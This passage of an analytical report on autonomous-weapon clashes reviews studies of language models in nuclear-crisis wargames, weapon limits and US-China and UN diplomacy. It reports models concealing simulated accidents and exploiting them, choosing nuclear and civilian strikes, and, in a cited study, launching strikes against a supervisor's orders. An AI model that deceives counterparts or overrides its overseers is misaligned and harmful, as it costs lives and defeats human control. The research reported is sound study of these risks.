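| 125 | Announces that nuclear weapons are under consideration | No |
| 250 | Tests a weapon or explodes one in a remote place | No |
| 450 | Strikes a military target with a tactical weapon | Yes |
| 575 | Strikes a military base in the enemy's homeland | Yes |
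| 725 | Makes several tactical strikes and threatens a strategic one | Yes |
| 850 | Targets major cities and demands surrender | No |
| 950 | Prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning | No |
| 1000 | Attacks the capital and population centres | Yes |

A player who went straight to 850 would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made a strategic threat when no one had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these came from three separate games in which nobody ever fired a nuclear weapon, the share of games with actual nuclear use would fall from 95 to 81 per cent. That is still very high, so the ambiguity affects the main result less than the disagreement among summaries might suggest.

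Nuclear use was much rarer as a share of moves. The models made about 650 choices in total. Leaving out the last turn of each game, they chose 450 or higher only 28 times, and the opponent de-escalated in response four times. A full strategic nuclear attack happened three times. Gemini chose one on the fourth turn of the scenario about a surprise attack. The other two happened because the simulation's accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 to 1000.

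No model chose any of the eight options below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The models' most conciliatory choice, made 45 times, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis.

### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and the median of its highest moves was 175, which means deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward without firing them. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and the median rose to 900. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

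In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The lack of another chance to catch up is a plausible motive for the strike.

GPT-5.2's earlier restraint had also misled its opponents. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude had based its prediction on how GPT-5.2 behaved under one set of conditions, and the prediction failed when the conditions changed, much as a targeting program can fail under distribution shift.

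The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so the tournament cannot isolate the effect of time, as Payne acknowledges. In the surprise-attack scenario, he told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, about a government facing overthrow, he told them that "all options must be considered". Any player who took those instructions seriously would be more likely to use nuclear weapons, with or without a deadline.

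The wording doesn't explain everything. The race for minerals contained no such encouragement, only a rule that the side with more territory after 15 turns would take all the deposits, yet GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games there. A good test would run the same scenario many times with and without the deadline, changing nothing else.

### Accidents that no model admitted

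Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a step at 125 or higher, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the action by one to three steps. Only the model whose action had changed was told that this was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

The program prompted the models to consider telling their opponent about an accident, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models tried to benefit from this. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now consider it unpredictable and that this gave it an opportunity. In another game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's population centres.

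This is the tournament result most relevant to a battle between autonomous forces. Resolving the crisis that Leys imagined on the Turkish border depended on Russia saying that its weapon might have malfunctioned. If a government relied on a language model to draft its messages, and the model tended to leave the opponent uncertain, the government might never send that explanation.

But the game gave the models little reason to be honest. An accident made their action more escalatory, which could win them territory, and the opponent could not check their explanation. A real government would have to consider its allies, its public and its reputation, and it might have wreckage or recordings to support its account. The result could reflect the lack of these things as much as any habit of the models.

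### The rules of the game or the habits of the model

Payne's scoring favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The models didn't see the formula's numbers for each step, but they saw the territory change and could learn from it. A model that made a concession while the other side attacked would normally lose territory, so it is less surprising that none of them made one.

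The rules also made nuclear war less damaging than it would be in reality. Nuclear fighting reduced both sides' forces, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched a full strategic attack on the same turn. A model could destroy the enemy's cities and win on territory. Few real leaders would call that a victory, especially if the enemy still had submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

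In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried a different design. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and could describe any move in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. At first the models also set their own goals.

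The first version of the game produced nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides ended the crisis without even a demonstration. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives a game gives its players might cause the escalation that other researchers attribute to the models.

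They ran each version only a few times and say that they cannot settle the question. Their design differed from Payne's in at least two ways, by allowing free-form moves and by setting no goals, and they don't know which difference mattered. The third version suggests that free-form moves alone are not enough to prevent nuclear use, but it doesn't show whether a menu would encourage nuclear use among players who had no set goal.

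Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay League and Dawson answer, offer another explanation. They argue that the text used to train language models contains a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and much less about de-escalation. A model told to settle a dispute on its own terms might draw on this material. Both explanations could be right, since a model's objective could determine when it looks for ways to apply pressure, and its training could determine which ways it finds.

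Payne's results show that the choice of model matters even when the rules stay the same. In his scenario about the three allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 and finished in 19. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going above 125. Each result comes from a single game, so chance may account for some of the difference. The results still fit the simple feedback model, in which the outcome depends on both sides' response rules.

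To separate the causes of escalation, League and Dawson propose running one version of one model through one scenario, varying only the type of moves and whether the players have a set goal. A few hundred runs might be enough. If escalation depended mainly on the goal, the results of the earlier experiments would reflect their rules more than the models.

The dispute matters in practice because governments give their forces objectives. An order to hold an island or break a blockade is more like the instruction to Red than like a game without goals. If League and Dawson are right, language models might seem restrained in a neutral test but escalate once an officer gives them a real mission. Their result would then be a reason to worry about how governments might use the models, even though it weakens the claim that the models are aggressive by nature.

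### Instructions to de-escalate

Simple changes to the prompt can greatly reduce escalation, at least in a small model. Elbaum and Panter reran the calmest of Rivera's scenarios, which begins without an invasion or cyber attack. They ran each set-up ten times on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training.

A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its word choices are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score to 3.33. The scores also varied less from run to run.

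They then left the temperature at 1 and changed the instructions. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response reduced it by 28 per cent. Asking it to write about strategies for de-escalation before acting worked best, reducing the score by 57 per cent. With this instruction the model took no nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten runs of the original set-up.

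Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on the use of language models in national security. Their results show that escalation in a simulation is not a fixed property of a model, because a change of fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800 had a large effect on it. This could also worry a government, since a careless edit, or a deliberate one by a hacker, might increase escalation.

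Another weakness of the experiment is that it gave all eight countries the same calming instruction, while in a real crisis a government can only instruct its own software. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so their results don't show whether a restrained country would have lost to an unrestrained one. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents repeatedly exploited this. A government that saw its cautious software losing would be tempted to remove the caution.

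### Choosing civilian targets

A battle between machines could become much harder to stop if it killed civilians. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's simulation to test whether the language models GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 would choose unlawful targets. Each model completed 30 runs of 14 turns, playing six unnamed countries in an air conflict. A third of the runs were set in the South China Sea, a third in Eastern Europe and a third in the Middle East.

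Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of these were messages, diplomatic steps, cyber operations and other actions short of a strike. The other 15 were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and ports, and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering.

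All three models attacked civilian targets, in between 5 and 20 of the 30 runs depending on the model. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, but only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically clear. The region had no detectable effect on the number of strikes on civilian targets.

These strikes were a small share of all actions. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 used fewer than 1.5 per cent of its available actions to attack civilians. Even a low rate matters, because an army should never decide to attack civilians. The models also tended to accept more harm as the crisis went on. Among strikes on civilian and mixed targets, the average number of expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall based these estimates on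 a few historical cases for each type of target and treats them as a rough way to compare models.

The menu probably influenced the results here too. A staff officer would not normally receive a list of options that included bombing both an airbase and a refugee camp. The models could have avoided the camp, but the list suggested it. Letting the models write their own moves would show whether they would propose such a strike without the suggestion.

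The software selected a target that the menu plainly labelled as civilian, so this failure also differs from misidentification, and better sensors would not have prevented it.

### From simulated leaders to a real battle

The language models in these experiments play presidents, cabinets and whole countries, and they reason about credibility and allies. The simpler software in a weapon does not, so Payne's tournament can't show whether two swarms would answer each attack with a larger one.

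These simulations also can't test speed or produce a flash war, because in all of them the control program waits for every player to finish before it starts the next turn. Payne's deadlines were set in turns rather than seconds, and a model could write pages of reasoning before each move.

The simulations are more relevant to the advice governments might receive during a battle. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project that Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril won in March 2025. It uses language models, under human oversight, to draft military plans and wargame possible actions. The Pentagon plans to use it first in its Pacific and European commands. A model could therefore draft a plan that an officer approves and autonomous weapons carry out.

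If a language model advised an officer, the officer's decision would matter as much as the model's recommendation. None of the simulations includes a person who reads the advice and decides whether to follow it, so they can't show whether that person would trust it too much or too little. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's tournament, as he expected, but newer models are not necessarily less likely to escalate. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulations, including some built to reason at length before answering. Models took catastrophic actions without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce this. Models also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

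Rankings of models also change from one test to another. Elbaum and Panter describe a study of 400 short scenarios by Jensen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated far less than a small version of Llama. Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to 3.5 Sonnet, threatened or used nuclear weapons at 450 or above on the escalation scale in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's simulation. Gemini-2.5 chose the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's simulation, while Gemini 3 Flash was the only model in Payne's to choose full nuclear war deliberately. Both the model versions and the tests differed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. A government therefore could not safely choose a model on the basis of its apparent restraint in someone else's simulation.

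League and Dawson point out that running a simulation a thousand times measures a model's biases precisely but doesn't correct them, because every copy of the model has the same biases. They also found that a model may repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. The two states in Payne's simulation resemble the Cold War superpowers closely enough that his models might have been repeating the period's strategic writing. He replies that models repeating the same writing should have behaved alike, and his didn't.

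The language of the prompts may also affect how much a model escalates. League and Dawson ask whether a model would escalate more or less if prompted in Mandarin or Russian. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) raises a similar question and notes that Payne ran all his games in English. Its premise is that a language might carry associations from the training text that strengthen restraint. If the effect exists, two governments could buy the same model, prompt it in different languages, and receive different advice about the same clash.

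The most useful experiment for understanding a first battle between autonomous forces would compare the loss of a machine with the loss of a crew. None of these simulations does so, and in Lamparth and colleagues' crisis the misfire always caused casualties. Lin-Greenberg made that comparison, but with only seven teams of people. With language models, researchers could change a few words in the prompt and run the crisis hundreds of times, then give it to human teams to see whether people respond in the same way.

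## How such a battle could be limited or stopped

A decision to stop fighting takes effect only when the order reaches the weapons and they carry it out. The enemy then has to recognise that they have stopped, and needs a reason not to take advantage of the pause.

The submersibles in Leys's last crisis never receive the order. Real forces could easily have the same problem. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the retired US submarine officer Thomas Shugart expects the United States and China to concentrate on disrupting each other's communications if they fight.

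Even a force that receives an order to halt needs time to stop. A drone that can't take new instructions in flight will still hit a target four minutes away. The enemy might then conclude that the halt was a trick. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing in advance when the last weapon will land.

A halt is easier to recognise in the air than under water. Radar can show drones turning back, but a submersible that has stopped searching for targets may be as silent as one waiting to attack. A force can also go quiet because jamming has disrupted it, and an enemy might mistake that for a peace offer.

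Even a clear halt can be dangerous for the side that stops first. Shugart argues that between navies with similar technology and training the larger one almost always wins, and that a smaller navy can become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise first salvo. Since nobody could halt both sides at once, each could stop attacking but leave its air defences on, so that the other would gain less by breaking the halt. But automatic defences might then fire at returning drones, much as the Patriot crew fired at a Tornado that was returning to base.

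### Limits built into the weapons

Some limits work without radio contact because engineers set them before launch. The simplest is a timer that makes a weapon disarm itself. States have accepted similar limits on mines. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. States now discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a protocol on mines, amended in 1996. The amended protocol allows armies to scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if at least 90 per cent will destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 will still work after 120 days.

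A seven-day timer would have prevented the disaster in Leys's story, where the ceasefire comes after two weeks. But the US Navy would have had to send new submersibles every week, and a Chinese commander who learned about the timer could have kept his ships in port until it ran out. Timers also fail occasionally. At the mine protocol's standard of one failure in 1,000, about three weapons in a force of 3,000 would stay active.

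An area limit confines a weapon to a defined zone, which keeps it away from shipping lanes or another country's coast. The enemy can then shelter outside the zone or fire from there. The weapon must also be able to determine its position, and a drone that navigates by landmarks has few to use over the open sea.

Recalling a drone requires a radio link and enough fuel for the return flight. A drone that must be able to return can fly only about half as far out as one that never does. Shugart cites the Rotem, an Israeli loitering munition that operators can order home if they don't use it in an attack. The recall order must also be hard to fake, because an enemy who could fake it might send a whole force home mid-battle.

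The hardest choice is what a weapon should do when its communication link fails. If it keeps fighting until it receives an order to stop, jamming can prolong the battle after both governments want it to end. If it fires only while it keeps receiving permission, the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because they can complete missions where communications are impossible. Holding fire by default would remove that advantage. A compromise would let a weapon that lost contact finish an attack it had begun but not start another.

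Before a war, failing to fire when necessary usually matters less than firing by mistake, so a navy could use the cautious setting in peacetime and drop it when fighting began. Shugart expects governments to do roughly this, and thinks the limits they place on their own lethal autonomy will probably be "swept aside under the pressure of large-scale combat". The limits might then prevent a battle but not help to stop one that had already started.

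### What a rival can check

A cautious setting reassures an opponent only if the opponent believes it is in use. Shugart therefore wants agreements between rivals to focus on what each side can observe. A navy can see where a rival's uncrewed boat is, how fast it moves, what markings and lights it carries, how it behaves in routine encounters and sometimes whether it is armed. The navy can also use its own radar to check the position the boat broadcasts.

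The navy can't easily tell whether the boat is autonomous or remotely controlled, what rules it follows when something attacks it or comes too close, or how its government would react to losing it. The navy may not even know who owns the boat, because manufacturers sell the same models to several countries and companies operate some boats for governments.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that remotely controlled and autonomous vehicles can be told apart once each side starts jamming the other, because the remotely controlled ones may stop working properly. By then it is too late for this to help prevent a war.

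This is a problem for one of the more attractive proposals, a "shoot second" declaration, in which a state promises that its armed autonomous systems will return fire but never fire first. If both sides kept the promise, no battle could begin with a deliberate machine attack. But an opponent can't inspect the rules for firing, and a software update could change them overnight. An opponent might test the promise by harassing a drone to see what it does, which Shugart calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". These tests could themselves cause accidents. The promise also doesn't limit how much force the drones use when they shoot back, so under the simple feedback model an exchange could still grow.

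Shugart recommends that neither country put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. This breaks his own principle, because he lists nuclear cargo among the things that are hard to verify. Such a ban may still be worthwhile, but it would depend on the two countries trusting each other.

It is easier to verify that a force has stopped fighting than to verify its software, at least for ground forces, surface ships and aircraft. Two governments could agree beforehand that a force ordered to stop will leave a named area, switch on its lights and broadcast its position. Each could then confirm the other's compliance without inspecting its code.

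### The CNAS–Hoover exercise

Shugart tested his proposals on experts in a 2023 workshop at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, and published his report in 2024. The workshop took place soon after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to Founders Pledge, a charity whose fund gave CNAS $100,000 for the project, the participants included American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and people from leading AI laboratories.

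Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran the scenario exercise, which was set in 2030. In it, China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, both powers also deployed large numbers of uncrewed submersibles, surface vessels and aircraft, some under remote control and some run by AI.

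The organisers divided the participants into groups and asked how the crisis might develop if different rules had been in force beforehand. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Shugart describes three options for such rules:

- *A declaration.* The United States, perhaps with its allies, announces that it will apply existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air to its own uncrewed vehicles.
- *Small amendments.* The United States and China revise their agreements so that both do this.
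- *A fuller agreement.* The two countries also ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, exchange more information, and create a way to warn each other that a vehicle has "gone rogue". In a crisis, either could announce areas where its uncrewed vehicles would operate only unarmed.

The existing rules have large gaps. A 2014 US–China memorandum appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at people but doesn't cover blinding a drone's camera or jamming its controls. Other rules require lookouts, which an uncrewed boat can't post.

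The proposal that best fits the failures theorists fear is for a state to warn the other side when one of its vehicles goes rogue. In Leys's scenario of a crisis on the Turkish border, Russia mentions a possible malfunction only after its weapon has killed people. A warning sent before the weapon fired would be more believable and would give the other side time to move its crews. But a state could send a false warning to excuse a deliberate attack, and it may have no sign that its own software has made a mistake.

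The participants concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave this way anyway. Predictable American vehicles would also cause fewer accidents, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes even among reckless ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but if the vehicles would behave the same way without the declaration, its main benefit is that China knows what to expect.

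Shugart reports from the exercise, however, that the rules may be ineffective once a crisis has become severe, when one or both sides might set them aside. His proposals allow for this by letting either side suspend almost all of the rules at any time. A public suspension would at least warn the other side, but that side might take it as a sign of imminent attack.

The result is only modest evidence for the rules. The participants were judging how a crisis might unfold, Shugart's article describes the outcome in general terms, and Founders Pledge mentions no Chinese officials among the participants.

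### A lower-stakes step

Shugart thinks governments might set the rules aside partly because uncrewed vehicles are useful in a crisis. He calls them a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a small step that lets a government apply pressure without killing anyone. Both sides can then show they are serious and still back down. Like Lin-Greenberg, he expects more frequent but milder clashes, including "bloodless violence".

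Rules that gave drones the same protection as crewed ships would make shooting down a drone as serious a breach as attacking a ship. That would weaken the option of attacking a drone as a smaller step in escalation. Negotiators have to decide whether to protect drones from attack or leave them as targets that states can hit with less risk of escalation.

The half-rung also depends on people controlling the response. A government that destroys one drone as a warning expects the other government to consider the warning before responding. If the other side's remaining drones return fire on their own, the warning starts a battle. The sinking of the crewed submarine in RAND's game showed that human control isn't enough by itself.

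### Incidents at Sea and the lost Reaper

The precedent usually cited for rules of conduct is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other and from shining searchlights at the bridges of the other side's ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss complaints.

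CNAS credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe, but Soviet warships were still deliberately pushing against American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade later. The agreement worked by changing the habits of captains, who could recognise an aimed gun and decide to turn away. A drone's designers would have to write that recognition into its software.

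On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone was lost. The incident showed that the agreement was out of date because it did not cover uncrewed aircraft. Shugart argues that the fighter's actions, which included flying in front of the drone, would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had been crewed. Extending the rules to uncrewed aircraft would give Washington clearer grounds for complaint.

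CNAS concedes that rules of conduct probably would not have prevented the collision with the Reaper drone, because a state that wants to break a rule can do so. The Russian pilot was interfering with the drone on purpose, even if he didn't mean to hit it. Such rules are better at preventing encounters that neither side wants.

Agreements can also limit a fight that they fail to prevent. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed in 2020 they fought with fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but firearms might have killed many more. An agreement to keep uncrewed vehicles unarmed in a disputed area could have a similar effect, because two drones that can only ram each other will do less damage than two that carry missiles.

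### The US–China channel

The United States and China began talks on the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024, but they went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials treated American worries as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

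Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in September 2026. Their Washington summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but American officials announced plans for a line on which each government could report AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a wider dialogue would meet by November. Neither government appears to have announced by the end of that month that it had taken place. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

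The AI incident channel that the US and China plan may not be designed for a clash between weapons. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to carry reports of AI agents breaking into websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Armed forces would need a different threshold and a much faster way to decide whether an incident meets it, because a drone battle could be over before technical staff had decided.

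Trump and Xi came closer to the subject of autonomous weapons when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi more vaguely as wanting AI to remain under human control, and that no written statement included the agreement. The word "major" could also allow the small automatic engagements from which a flash war would grow.

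Older military contacts may be more useful. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that Chinese and American officers met in the week of the Shenzhen meeting to review their rules for air and sea encounters. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. The officers who met in Shanghai could add uncrewed vehicles to their existing rules, as Shugart recommends.

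But the contacts have failed under pressure before. The maritime talks, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They didn't resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. Shugart believes that Beijing treats such links as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington values them most when relations are worst. A channel that closes during crises over Taiwan would do little to stop a battle near the island.

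### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have more participants and have moved more slowly. In early September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a text that left open whether a future agreement should be legally binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The next month, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

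The treaty conference in Geneva that November could act only by consensus among its 128 member states. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and that the talks ended after four in the morning. The conference plans to draft an accord by 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the accord should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

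### A ban or rules of conduct

Most campaigners want to ban only some autonomous weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly call for a protocol that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Red Cross would also prohibit unpredictable ones.

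A ban on targeting people would protect civilians and soldiers, but it might leave a battle between machines legal, since a drone that hunts other drones doesn't target anyone. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons addresses the problem more directly, but it would be hard to apply because the owner's tests can't show how a weapon will behave against an unfamiliar enemy.

Shugart considers rules of conduct more realistic than a ban. He thinks the large-scale deployment of lethal autonomous weapons at sea and in the air is probably inevitable, because both sides expect jamming and because weapons such as the Harpy are already close to being fully autonomous. Compliance with a ban would also be hard to verify, because the ban would apply to software.

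Campaigners answer that the weapons will be much harder to give up once armies depend on them. They can also point out that rules that either side can suspend at any time offer little protection in the worst crises, as Shugart himself admits. The difficulty of inspection need not prevent a ban. The 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and states accepted it before such weapons had become common. But far more generals think they need autonomy than thought they needed blinding lasers.

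If the consensus talks fail, supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence manufacturers and smaller armies, but it wouldn't bind the forces that Shugart worries about most.

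As ways to stop a battle that has already begun, both approaches leave out weapons that can't receive the ceasefire order. A new agreement modelled on the mine protocol could require every autonomous weapon to disarm itself after a fixed time. No rival could inspect the timer in advance. But if a submersible sank a ship three weeks into a ceasefire, and investigators could trace the submersible to its owner, they would have good evidence that its timer had failed or had never existed.
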